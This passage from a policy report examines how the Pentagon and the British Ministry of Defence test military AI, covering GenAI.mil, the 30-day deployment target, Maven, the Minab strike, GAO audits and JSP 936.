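Its practical result for program managers was a toolkit, launched on December 11, 2024. CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024) describes a version of the Responsible AI toolkit with 33 tools added for generative AI, including one that helps project leaders decide whether generative AI suits the job. The chief AI office called the toolkit a "technical resource," and Radha Plumb, who then ran the office, said that turning rules into a toolkit would let the military deploy the technology rapidly. As with the original, project leaders apply the toolkit to their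 own systems, so the person who wants the model also assesses it. The launch announcement mentions no outside check or pass mark.

### From the 2025 contracts to GenAI.mil

In 2025 the Pentagon awarded $200 million contracts for "frontier AI" projects to OpenAI, xAI, Google and Anthropic, according to an article posted by JTNC, a military networking center. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published any test that a model had to pass for its developer to win a contract. This is less concerning because the contracts are for developing prototypes, and the decision to use them comes later.

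The same year, the Pentagon moved the chief AI office, which had reported to the deputy secretary, under its research chief. Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the office, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the move had let the office work much more quickly. The research chief already oversaw developmental testing, so the move made one official responsible for both getting AI to users and much of the policy on testing it.

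GenAI.mil, the department-wide service, opened on December 9, 2025, with Google's Gemini. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok followed on August 31, 2026. All three had cleared Impact Level 5, a security standard for cloud systems that hold sensitive but unclassified data.

More is known about ChatGPT's preparation for military use than about the others'. Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) quotes a former defense official who called the process "arduous." The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs military networks, builds a separate environment for the model. It has to find computing power, track users' permissions and anticipate what they will ask. The NSA looks for ways an attacker could get into the environment or the model could get out of it.

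These are serious tests, run by agencies that didn't make the product, but they mainly cover security. In its release announcing ChatGPT's arrival, the Department of War cites the product's security accreditation but doesn't mention how often ChatGPT gives wrong answers on military work.

For much of what people do on GenAI.mil, this may be enough. OpenAI and Pentagon officials told Nextgov that they didn't want to use OpenAI's models for combat, and a mistake on a travel form is easy to fix. But the official uses also include planning and logistics, and a small error rate can still produce many mistakes. If two million people each asked ten questions a week and 1% of the answers contained a serious mistake, they would receive 200,000 such answers a week. The harm would depend on how many the users caught, which a security test doesn't measure.

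The Pentagon cited competition as the reason for the expansion. An official told Vincent that the department was moving "at wartime speed" to deploy AI faster than its adversaries could adapt. In September the Pentagon's top AI officer answered calls to slow AI development by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach," according to Graham.

### Thirty days after public release

Hegseth's January 2026 strategy set a target for how quickly new commercial models should reach troops. It directs the Department of War's chief AI office to arrange deliveries so that the latest models can be "deployed within 30 days of public release." It also makes this "a primary procurement criterion" for future models, so a company that can't keep up could lose the contract. The order is slightly looser than the flat 30-day requirement that Kane and Chaudhry describe, because the office must make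 fast deployment possible but doesn't have to deploy every model within 30 days.

Hegseth's stated reason was that the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old." Another primary criterion was to be a benchmark for "objectivity," by which the strategy means freedom from ideological tuning. The strategy named no such criterion for accuracy on military tasks. It did order the chief AI office to measure how much people used AI systems and how the systems affected missions, but those measurements come after fielding.

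Earlier practice was far slower. Microsoft took 18 months to make GPT-4 available in its top-secret government cloud, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026). OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) is dated February 9, so ChatGPT took almost seven months from announcement to launch, even with the new strategy in force. Much of each period went into building a secure place to run the model rather than testing it, and an updated version can run in the same place.

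Thirty days contain about 21 working days. If installation and security checks take six of them, which is optimistic, 15 remain for testing how well the model works. The trial counts below assume that an expert needs five minutes to check an answer and can do this for six hours a day. They use the same formula as for the drone.

| What testers want to know | Evidence needed | What it would take |
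|---|---|---|
| Has the update lost old abilities? | 10,000 fixed questions that a computer can score | Perhaps one night |
| Is the model 99% reliable on one task, with 95% confidence? | 299 varied answers without an error | One expert for just over four days |
| Is it that reliable on each of 50 tasks? | 14,950 answers without an error | 14 experts for the full 15 days |
| Does a dangerous fault occur less than once in 10,000 answers? | 29,956 answers without the fault | 28 experts for the full 15 days, unless a computer can recognize the fault |
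| Do users stop checking the answers after a month? | A month of ordinary use | More time than there is |

A well-staffed team could therefore learn a good deal in 30 days. Language models are in some ways easier to test than drones, because a prompt costs almost nothing and can't cause a collision. But the 30-day target rules out long trials with ordinary users and leaves no time to fix a fault and test again.

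The testing workload also depends on how many companies supply models. On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon increased the number of companies whose AI it allowed on its most highly classified networks from one to eight. Kane and Chaudhry write that it did not add evaluation staff or infrastructure to match. If each company released a new model every two months, testers would receive 48 a year and have about four in progress at any time. They would then need 56 experts instead of the 14 in the table.

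Kane and Chaudhry think many of the barriers the strategy removed were overdue for removal, but they object that nobody built the capacity to evaluate the systems this let through. They also argue that rushed evaluation is self-defeating, because troops learn to avoid a model whose faults nobody has identified. In the same article, they worry that troops will defer too much to a model that writes confidently and gives precise coordinates. Both could happen, to different people or at different times, and only trials with users would show which is more common.

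A company could give military testers a model several weeks before its public release. The 30 days start at release, so this would allow longer testing without changing the target. Officials could instead reduce the testing work through the strategy's waiver process. A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly under the research chief, runs that process.

### What is known about testing Maven and Claude

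Maven is the targeting software that grew out of the project Shanahan once led. Palantir makes the current version, the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and helps officers find and rank targets. In the war on Iran that began on February 28, 2026, U.S. Central Command used Anthropic's language model, Claude, through Maven.

Accounts differ on how the command used Claude. Kane and Chaudhry write that the command used it to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. This matters for testing because a program that drafts summaries for analysts needs different tests from one that ranks targets.

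In tests of object recognition, Maven was correct about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times cites. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's score fell below 30%. The figures are at least two years older than the war, and Palantir may have improved the software considerably since then. They also cover only one of Maven's functions, and Maven could recognize a building correctly while relying on a file that is wrong about who is inside.

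The Pentagon does not appear to have published any test of Claude and Maven working together, though it may have run classified ones. Its rules required little testing specific to the combination. The AI testing manual excludes generative models, and Directive 3000.09 applies to weapons, a category that may not include software that advises a human planner.

Test results also did not decide whether Claude stayed in national security systems. Vincent reported that Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and use in lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded that it allow any lawful use. Around the time the war began, the department labeled the company a supply-chain risk and ordered its products removed from those systems. In August a federal judge called those actions "illegal and baseless."

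### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026). Iranian authorities reported at least 175 deaths.

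The best-supported explanation is that Central Command officers set the target coordinates using outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Human Rights Watch (2026) attributes this account to a preliminary military investigation described in The New York Times. The Decoder reported that the military had also missed a note identifying the site as a school.

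People apparently had a chance to catch the mistake. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency," according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Torpey recounts that in September, officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review told Bloomberg that over-reliance on Palantir's AI was one of several preventable failures.

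Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, a September 2026 article in Outlook India. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site, but describes AI's role as unresolved. Even if Maven recommended it, the software may have correctly processed a false record. Claude's role, if any, is not established. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know whether the military had used Claude in the strike, The Next Web reported.

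No public evidence links the strike to a test that the Pentagon skipped, shortened or waived. The January strategy was seven weeks old when the war began, and no published account connects its 30-day target to the software used that day. An official quoted by Egypt Independent said the failures behind the strike went back years. The expediency that CNN's sources described seems to have come from the pace of the war with Iran rather than from a technology race with China.

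Testing could still be relevant, because testers can measure over-reliance. They could give officers a list of targets, plant some outdated records in it and count how many the officers catch at wartime speed. Suppose 20 records in a list of 1,000 are dangerously out of date. On average, officers who catch 99% of them will miss one in about every five lists, while officers who catch 90% will miss two in every list. Testers could also check how often the alerts appear, since people stop reading a warning that comes up on every other target. It isn't public whether anyone ran such a trial on Maven before the war.

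More automation might also have helped. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts think software could compare each target with public maps and flag conflicts for a person to review. Such a check might have caught the school if officers had heeded the flag.

The investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April. In July, members of Congress demanded that the Pentagon release them (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). The Pentagon had still not done so by November 26, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

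## What auditors found in Pentagon AI programs, 2022–2026

The public may wait a long time for the Minab findings, but auditors have published a good deal about how the Pentagon runs its AI programs. GAO and the Inspector General, the Pentagon's internal watchdog, check whether offices follow policy, mainly by reading documents and interviewing officials. Neither tests weapons itself, so their reports cover plans and staffing in detail but include very little about how often a model is wrong.

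### Missing policies, 2022–2024

The early audits found fairly basic gaps. In 2022 GAO reviewed the Pentagon's 2018 AI strategy and related plans. According to MeriTalk, GAO found that the nine documents lacked full descriptions of the resources, investments and risks involved in adopting AI. In 2023 GAO found that the department had no guidance on buying AI and, according to Airforce Technology, no concrete plan or timeline for producing that guidance.

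That December, GAO examined the Pentagon's AI workforce. The Pentagon had identified some jobs that involve AI, such as computer scientist, but FEDweek reported that the department had not made anyone responsible for defining and identifying its AI workforce as a whole. Without knowing how many AI specialists it has, the department will struggle to tell whether it has enough of them to test AI.

The Pentagon fixed some of these problems. It issued a new AI strategy in November 2023, and in March 2024 it issued guidance for reviewing the strategy every year. GAO accepted this as meeting one of its 2022 recommendations. The workforce problem has lasted longer. As of August 2024, the Pentagon planned to assign codes to AI jobs by September 2026, but it said it needed more money to finish the work. A year later it had sent GAO no further information.

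In a November 2024 evaluation of the chief AI office, the DoD Inspector General found similar delays in the policy meant to explain who was in charge of AI. The evaluators had also planned to examine how the office bought and developed AI, but they dropped that part when they saw how much policy was missing and said they would consider it for a future evaluation.

In February 2022 the deputy secretary of defense ordered a charter for the new chief AI office by June 1 of that year. In June 2024 the charter and the instruction meant to accompany it were still drafts. The evaluators also found more than 60 official documents assigned to the four organizations that had merged to form the office, and the drafts addressed six of them.

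Without a charter, officials disagreed about their jobs. The chief AI office and the chief information officer both had duties involving "digital infrastructure" but understood the term differently, so both worried that their responsibilities overlapped. Test teams, which need computing power and data, would have had reason to wonder which office to ask.

Officials blamed the charter's delay on the coordination it required across the department and a staff shortage in the office that publishes policy. They did not cite competition with China or pressure to field AI quickly. The chief AI office disputed part of the criticism, saying it already had guidance for carrying out its strategy, and the evaluators closed their recommendation on that guidance after seeing the final version. The charter had come out by October 2026, when GAO cited it as a source of the chief AI office's authority over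 AI policy.

The testing rules, including Directive 3000.09, stayed in force throughout, and the operational testing office issued its AI manual less than a month after the Inspector General's report. The delays are better evidence of slow bureaucracy than of haste.

### Do testers join programs early enough?

In a study of weapons testing published in December 2025 after more than two years of work, GAO compared the test policies of the Pentagon, the Army, the Navy and the Air Force with four practices it had found at leading companies. Its auditors also visited a test organization in each of the three military departments and read the purchasing strategies and test plans of eight programs.

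The table sets out the four practices, using the Army's imaginary drone as the example.

| Practice | What it would mean for the drone | What department-wide test policy required |
|---|---|---|
| Involve testers early | Testers help plan the purchase and get access to the maker's data and digital models | A part in planning, though the developmental test policy left out major programs; nothing about access to digital models |
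| Test in repeated rounds | Engineers fix a fault and fly again before the design is final | Repeated rounds for software programs, and for cyber testing in all programs |
| Use digital twins and threads | Testers use a virtual copy of the drone that updates with new data, and designers and testers share one source of information | Consideration of twins for some software programs |
| Collect users' opinions throughout | Soldiers comment on each version | User feedback for urgent needs |

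GAO found no evidence that any of the eight programs had used the practices in testing. Officials in nearly half the programs said they had not consulted testers when writing their purchasing strategies. Some programs did not form a test team until after they had written the strategy, by which time the contract might already have left out the data testers would need.

GAO warned that the results from its small sample of eight programs do not generalize. But the auditors favored programs that seemed likely to use modern design tools or test methods, so the average program may well be further behind. The eight were mostly crewed aircraft, ships and vehicles, such as the F-35 fighter and the Ford-class aircraft carrier, which is a greater limitation for the question of AI. GAO also excluded classified programs, which would rule out much of Replicator.

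Program managers' incentives seem to explain some of the problem. Navy testers told GAO that many programs put off testing while they work on other problems, and that nothing in the purchasing system encourages managers to bring in testers sooner. A manager who tests early may uncover flaws while the program can still be canceled.

### Why repeated testing can be faster

GAO does not think testing causes most delays. It says a failed test often reveals that a program's schedule depended on optimistic assumptions. If testers had waited another year, the Army would have owned more drones with the same fault.

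Suppose the drone has six faults, and testers can't find each one until the one before it is fixed. It crashes on landing, so nobody discovers that it overheats on long flights, and because it never flies for long, nobody discovers that it loses its position at sunset. Finding all six faults takes six rounds of testing. If engineers wait for a signed report each time and a round takes eight weeks, the program needs 48 weeks. If they see the data on the same day and a round takes two weeks, the program needs 12 weeks to fly the same missions.

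Early rounds also save money, because moving a sensor on a prototype costs less than moving it on 1,000 drones the Army has already accepted. GAO saw teams at the leading companies use such rounds to reach a "minimum viable product," the first version useful enough to put into service, and then improve it in later versions.

Digital models can shorten the rounds of testing further. Army testers told GAO that they model their vehicle ranges digitally and can run many more trials than a physical range allows, including trials in weather that isn't available that day. Those trials are useful for testing an AI model only if simulated conditions such as fog affect its performance the way real ones would.

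This is a strong argument for testing early, but repeated rounds of testing are better at finding faults than at proving that none remain. The final version of the drone would still need to complete 299 missions without a failure to support a claim of 99% reliability.

GAO's four practices cover when testers get involved, how often they test and whom they ask, but not how many trials they run or how difficult those trials are. A program could therefore adopt all four, fly its drone every week on a clear day, and still learn little about whether the drone works under jamming.

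### The Pentagon's answer

GAO made 13 recommendations, four to the Secretary of Defense and three to each of the three military departments. In nearly all of them, it asked the Pentagon to write the practices into binding policy. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

The agreement may be weaker than those numbers indicate. The Air Force accepted all three of its recommendations but answered two of them by citing its current policy, which GAO had already read and found inadequate. The Pentagon replied that test policy could not require testers' involvement in purchasing strategies until the acquisition chief had changed purchasing policy. The Navy wanted to wait for the same change before revising its own rules. The acquisition chief's office accepted the recommendation, so the timing of changes to test policy and the Navy's rules depends largely on how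 soon that office acts.

The rejected recommendation would have required the Navy's testers to write agreements on how they would collect users' views throughout testing. The Navy said its policy already required programs to work with fleet operators. GAO replied that working with operators to choose the test conditions is different from asking them about the weapon repeatedly as it changes.

In comments on the draft, the Navy and the Pentagon also complained that GAO had unfairly blamed testing for delays. GAO said it had not meant to, and clarified the text.

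Hegseth's purchasing overhaul of November 2025 came too late for GAO to assess, but GAO thought it echoed several of the practices and encouraged the Navy to use it as a starting point. The overhaul also directs the department to "reduce test oversight" and streamline test requirements, which allows programs to field weapons with fewer outside checks. GAO had not recommended those changes; it wanted programs to field weapons faster by starting tests sooner.

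The research chief's office had been drafting a developmental test policy that would spread testing over a weapon's whole life. The Army was drafting its own to replace a June 2018 policy, but officials could not estimate when they would publish it. The Army was still testing under rules older than the current purchasing routes and all of the Pentagon's AI testing rules.

### Ten AI projects

The Pentagon has always presented Responsible AI as a way to adopt AI faster. According to GAO's October 2026 study of the effort, the 2022 plan for Responsible AI holds that trust and accuracy overcome hesitancy and so speed up adoption. Officials said the division that runs Responsible AI had to build trust through "rigorous assessment, test and evaluation, and monitoring" and also remove policy barriers. Flournoy's group made the same argument in 2020.

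The auditors surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists them as the five armed services, two intelligence agencies, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. The projects included automatic target recognition and "agentic" AI, which can carry out tasks with some independence. The survey ran from June 12 to August 14, 2025, and GAO's project summaries used information up to March 2026, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

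| What GAO asked about | Answers from the ten |
|---|---|
| Whether the project's requirements matched the Responsible AI tenets | Four said none did |
| Whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment | Seven said yes, three did not know |
| Whether the office had identified risks in operational use | Six said yes, four said no |
| Whether guidance set up oversight bodies | Nine had done this or begun to |
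| Whether guidance set up oversight activities | Seven had taken steps |

The answers about requirements matter most for testing, because under the 2024 manual each program's own requirements determine what counts as passing. Without a requirement that the drone keep working when the scenery changes, it can pass even if it doesn't. More than two years after Directive 3000.09 called for testable Responsible AI requirements in weapons, four of the ten projects had no requirements that matched the tenets, although some of the projects may not have been weapons.

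The tenets come from Hicks's memorandum of May 2021 and include continuous monitoring. Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, pointed out in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that a memo is not a department instruction. She also said that some of the projects were in early stages and that most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. A team still building its prototype may reasonably not know who will monitor the system in service. But it should know before it signs a contract, because the maker may have to build in a way to record what the model does.

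Six teams said they had found risks in their new military systems, probably because they had been looking for them. The four teams that had found none are more worrying, unless their projects were too new or too limited to have been used near an operation.

The sample is too small to give a rate for the whole department, as GAO acknowledged. Even if the auditors had drawn ten projects at random from the 378 that the Pentagon had reported, four out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 12% to 74%, at 95% confidence. They did not draw them at random, so the uncertainty is greater than that range suggests. The total is also uncertain, since EconoTimes reported that officials in the chief AI office thought it was probably higher than 378 and were still asking for information.

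The answers also came from officials describing their own projects. They had a reason to make those projects sound well run, so the admission that no requirements matched the tenets is more believable than the assurance that someone will monitor the system. The seven who said yes to monitoring were promising that it would happen, which an auditor could check by returning in two years and asking to see the records.

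### Three people and a lapsed council

A 2023 memo authorized ten positions for the chief AI office's Responsible AI Division, including one for an AI ethicist. As of February 2026, the division had filled three. Officials told GAO that the division was unlikely to fill the rest or add staff while the department restructured it after the chief AI office moved under the research chief. Three people could not work closely with 378 projects. The officials GAO surveyed said more access to people who knew the guidelines would help them.

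The division's work was also well behind. The 2022 plan divided Responsible AI into 64 lines of effort, and 29 were still incomplete in April 2026, according to the chief AI office's records. The count of 35 finished lines may overstate progress because it gives every line equal weight. Officials said that one of the first completed required each part of the department to name a Responsible AI lead, which is much easier than working out how to test whether a model can be trusted.

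Most of the coordination was supposed to happen in the Responsible AI Working Council, which was created in May 2021 but did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. During the gap, the Joint Staff had trouble coordinating work under the 2022 plan, and the Air Force, while setting up its own oversight, found it hard to learn what other parts of the department were doing. Bot Mutiny reports that officials from four components in all told GAO they had run into problems that working together would have helped solve.

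The lapse began before President Trump took office in January 2025, and his administration let it continue for about seven months. Officials said they had been busy with other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide effort on managing AI risk, both of which are safety work of a kind. The explanation fits late 2024 quite well, since the chief AI office launched the toolkit on December 11. It is less convincing for the following spring and summer, unless the government-wide effort took up all of that time.

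A very small staff stopped holding the council's meetings, which no rule required. Nobody in these accounts says that the meetings stopped because China was ahead or because people in a program wanted to avoid scrutiny. The council still has no charter setting out its members' duties or how often it must meet, and GAO warned that it could stop meeting again.

The empty posts are more closely connected to the orders of 2025 and 2026. When Hegseth presented his AI strategy in January 2026, he complained about "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years," NPR reported. The division's staff had good reason to doubt that anyone new would be hired. But officials told GAO that the posts were empty because of the reorganization, and the division had already had well over a year to hire before Hegseth took charge of the Pentagon.

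The strategy also changed the scope of Responsible AI, which GAO notes now includes using models without vendors' restrictions on lawful military uses. Removing those restrictions may give commanders more choice, but it does not show testers whether a model works. The strategy also directed the chief AI office to align existing AI policy with the new strategy.

The chief AI office's policy branch has begun to use "sandboxes," in which several agencies check actual uses of AI against existing policy to find gaps in the policy and problems with safety or performance. If the agencies found that no rule covered an AI agent that retrains itself in the field, for example, officials could write one before the agent reached a unit.

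GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on the division's staffing, and the Pentagon agreed to both by email. As of October 22 it had done neither, but GAO had published the report only eight days earlier. GAO's older recommendations on AI collaboration and the AI workforce are a better guide to whether the Pentagon follows through. They were still open in May 2026, and GAO has asked Congress to consider ordering the Pentagon to carry them out.

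### Contracts that leave out the testing

Test teams need the right to examine the systems they test, as well as enough staff. An Air Force official told GAO in the Responsible AI survey that companies' proprietary models came with too little information about their data, algorithms or characteristics. In the weapons testing study, Air Force testers said that getting data and models from a contractor had sometimes taken an extra year of negotiation. Under the 2024 manual, program managers are supposed to settle these rights in the contract, but the manual came too late for the many contracts the Pentagon had already signed.

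GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examines 13 AI purchases, four of them at the Pentagon and the rest at three other agencies, along with 44 related contracts and agreements. Officials at all four agencies said early testing and continuous evaluation were difficult when buying AI. They also had trouble finding the technical experts needed to set performance measures and judge whether the vendor has met them.

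The clearest example of an agency giving up testing to move faster comes from outside the military. The Federal Emergency Management Agency wanted AI to help local communities write disaster plans. It could not meet its deadlines with a new contract, so it used an existing one. That limited the terms it could set, so officials could not require the vendor to test the system after the award. An ordinary deadline led to this even without competition with China, much as a funding deadline did for the V-22.

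The Pentagon's own cases are mixed. Officials working on Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite images and maps, met for two days with lawyers and contracting staff to work out what data rights they needed, but still wanted more training. The Army's Project Linchpin, which sets up shared infrastructure for AI, contracted for test and evaluation services. Its officials told GAO that the old habit of developing a system for five years and then only maintaining it does not suit AI.

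GAO found that the Pentagon had no requirement to collect lessons from its AI purchases, and officials said they were not prepared to share such lessons because policy did not require it. The Pentagon agreed to change this. If the Army's drone program wrote a good contract clause giving testers access to the training data, for example, another program could copy it. Collecting and sharing lessons would cost very little and would make testing better and buying faster, so a trade-off between speed and testing does not easily explain why the Pentagon had not done it earlier.

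GAO chose the 13 cases to cover a variety of contracts and technologies, so they can't be used to estimate how common any problem is. The auditors worked with officials to pick the four Pentagon cases from a classified list of more than 200 AI-related activities. Outsiders can't see which activities on that list the auditors passed over.

### The Navy's autonomous vessels

The Navy was slow and also struggled with development. GAO's *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes decades of research on autonomous systems, few of which became regular programs. For its two largest efforts at sea, the Large Unmanned Surface Vessel and the Extra Large Unmanned Undersea Vehicle, the Navy fixed all the requirements early and then developed the vessels in sequence. GAO links this approach to long schedules and vessels that are less useful by the time they arrive.

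Fixed requirements also make a test less informative, even when it goes to plan. If the Navy decides in the first year how a boat should avoid other vessels, and an enemy learns in the fourth year how to fool its sensors, the boat can pass every originally planned test and still collide with something. GAO wanted the Navy to refine requirements as trials show what the boats can do. It found that the Navy was experimenting more, and that this was helping officials work out how to use the systems and what to ask for.

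GAO attributes the slow progress to turnover among senior leaders, shifting priorities, and competition for money with crewed ships and submarines. Navy leaders had known for more than a decade that they needed a different approach. They published a plan for one in 2021 but had not put it into practice as of March 2025. The Navy accepted GAO's three recommendations orally, and later that year it put a single executive in charge of buying its autonomous systems.

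GAO interviewed more than 200 officials for this study, far more than took part in the Responsible AI survey. But the original report is secret, and the public version, which did not appear until June 2026, omits details of the vessels and their technology and contains no test results. The auditors finished on March 31, 2025, less than two months before the Navy's failed drone-boat exercise in May.

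## Testing rules in Britain, Australia and NATO, 2021–2026

American allies have also told their forces to adopt AI faster. If the fear of falling behind weakens testing, their testing rules should have weakened too. Britain is the most useful comparison, because its Ministry of Defence has published both its rules on testing AI and a report on how its organizations carry them out.

### Britain's 2022 strategy

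In June 2022 a British defence minister promised Parliament programs that would "dramatically accelerate" the adoption of AI, according to Hansard (2022), the parliamentary record. The minister's reasons included national advantage in AI technology and a plan to make Britain a science superpower by 2030. The foreword to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) cited Russia's invasion of Ukraine and threats from other states. Computer Weekly reported that one of the strategy's four objectives was to adopt AI "at pace and scale."

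The UK Ministry of Defence published an ethics policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), alongside the strategy. It set out five principles, one of which requires AI systems to be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure." The minister said in the same Hansard statement that the policy contained a "robust controls framework" for all military AI. But the principles were too general for a project team to test a drone against, and the ministry took another 29 months to publish detailed rules. By then it had many AI projects under way.

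The UK's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* said that the armed forces had to keep their technological edge, and acknowledged that AI posed significant challenges for defence. In March 2024 Paul Lincoln, a senior official, told a Commons committee that the Ministry of Defence had made "substantial progress" on the strategy, according to a UK Parliament transcript. Two months later, the ministry's ethics advisers heard that responsible AI "is not free" and that budgets would have to cover training, skills and technical assurance, according to the *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024*.

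### What JSP 936 requires

The UK Ministry of Defence set out its detailed rules in *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936. It said the rules were needed because the forces had to embrace AI "at pace" to keep their military edge, and because the public and Parliament needed assurance that they were doing so safely. Like Flournoy's group in the United States, the ministry argued that careful early work would remove obstacles to adoption later.

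If the British Army bought the imaginary tank-finding drone, the project team would have to define the conditions in which its AI is meant to work, such as desert in daylight, and show that it performs acceptably across all of them, including at their limits. The team would also have to show that the drone behaves safely outside those conditions. It need not find tanks in snow, for example, but it must do something harmless there, such as classifying nothing. The testing requirement in NSPM-11, the American memorandum of 2026, did not cover safe behaviour outside the intended conditions.

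As in the United States, a separate team must use its own data to verify the model. After an update, testers must check the old abilities as well as the new ones. If the drone began as a civilian product, they must identify how war differs from its original setting and measure how much its performance drops.

AI from outside suppliers must meet the same standard as AI that Britain's Ministry of Defence builds itself. Luke Pollard, a defence minister, repeated this in October 2025 when a member of Parliament asked about testing requirements in private contracts, according to Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2025).

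JSP 936 also covers more kinds of AI than the American testing manual, which came out a month later and excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning. The British examples include language models for personnel work and reinforcement learning for command and control. But most of the detailed duties in JSP 936 concern models that developers train and check on fixed datasets, and are little help in evaluating a language model.

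Neither country sets a minimum score or number of trials. British teams must choose their own performance targets and demonstrate them with a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure. The ministry suggests that AI should perform at least as well overall as whatever it replaces. Maven would have missed that benchmark as a replacement for human analysts, since it recognized objects correctly about 60% of the time and the analysts 84%, according to American figures from 2024.

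This is a sensible benchmark, and checking a model against a modest target needn't take much testing. Classifying 18 varied pictures without a mistake would show, with 95% confidence, that a model is at least 84% accurate. But the comparison is optional, and testers must first measure how accurate humans are.

### Who approves a risky system

Each use of AI in the British forces gets a risk rating that combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. The organization that owns a minor or moderate risk can approve it. A major risk goes to a body that covers the whole Ministry of Defence, such as the committee that approves investments. The highest risks go to the second permanent secretary, who is one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or in exceptional cases to ministers.

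A cheap system can reach the ministry's most senior officials because of what it might do, even if its price is too low to send it there. In the United States, a cheap drone gets outside review of its tests only if the operational testing office adds it to the oversight list.

However, teams rate the risk that remains by assuming their safeguards are "in place and working as intended," which is a weakness because tests are partly meant to find out whether safeguards work. The drone over the town with 20 tanks wrongly flagged 49 other vehicles. If the soldier rejects 99% of those false alarms, he approves about one bad strike every two flights, compared with about five per flight if he rejects 90%. A team that assumed 99% without testing it could rate the drone's risk too low, and the decision might then stay with the organization that wants the drone.

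The ministry gives special attention to AI in weapons, which should catch some of these cases. Its rules require a separate team to verify the model, but they do not create an equivalent of the American operational testing office, and no outside tester has to approve the test plan. Independent ethics assurance is only recommended, even for large projects.

### An "aiming point"

The ministry's cover note weakens the rules somewhat. It describes JSP 936 as "the aiming point or ideal end state," because many of the tools and frameworks that teams need were still in development. The note says a team that can't comply should understand the risk and plan a route to compliance. The main text also lets teams "tailor" requirements that their AI can't meet, after assessing the additional risk. There is no time limit on tailoring and no duty to tell Parliament about it.

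Britain openly accepts that not every project can comply at once. A British program may therefore not need a formal waiver to field AI with less evidence than the rules call for, so a count of waivers would understate the exceptions.

The UK Ministry of Defence relies on yearly statements to enforce its rules. Each of its organizations names a senior officer for responsible AI and reports to the second permanent secretary on whether it is following the rules, with evidence that an auditor could check. The ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) summarizes the first statements, from 17 organizations ranging from the Army to the police force that guards defence sites. The ministry judged its own work to be "at a formative stage." Over half the organizations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, but all 17 had too few qualified people, which the ministry called the most significant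 challenge.

The senior officers are responsible for making sure that systems are tested and certified, but they do not do this work themselves, so the shortage of specialists matters more than the number of officers. Some organizations also wanted more consistent contract terms. GAO found inconsistent terms in American AI purchases too.

The ministry concluded that oversight matched the amount of AI each organization used. That may be true, but the published summary omits the number of AI systems, their risk ratings, how many requirements teams had tailored and how many systems had failed a test. It also mentions recommendations without listing them.

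*UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, November 2026) reported the results of a freedom of information request. The ministry leaves individual staff to verify information that AI generates. JSP 936 requires documents made with AI to disclose it, but exempts common office tools when the risk from the resulting material is low, and makes the user responsible for checking the output. Whether the ministry broke its rules therefore depends on who decides that a policy document is low-risk, and those decisions would be hard to review without a central record.

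Outside specialists see a shortage of practical methods. *AI Assurance in UK Defence*, a June 2026 paper by Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow, concluded that JSP 936 was a foundation that still needed better methods, guidance and organizational skills, according to an automated summary on Pulse Augur. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) argues that recent reforms have made British purchasing faster without necessarily dealing with what is different about AI. It recommends that the ministry become a better-informed customer and help build a market of trusted companies that check AI systems.

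The ministry's Defence AI Centre has filled part of the gap by publishing a handbook for practitioners. The law firm Burges Salmon describes it as an important indication of how the ministry expects developers to design AI and prove that it works.

### Autonomous aircraft

If the drone flies, it also comes under Britain's Military Aviation Authority, which regulates all military flying. The regulator divides uncrewed aircraft into open, specific and certified categories, and asks for more evidence as the danger to other people increases. JSP 936 leaves such safety rules in force and requires teams to add any risks from the AI to the aircraft's existing safety case, the documented argument that the aircraft is safe to operate.

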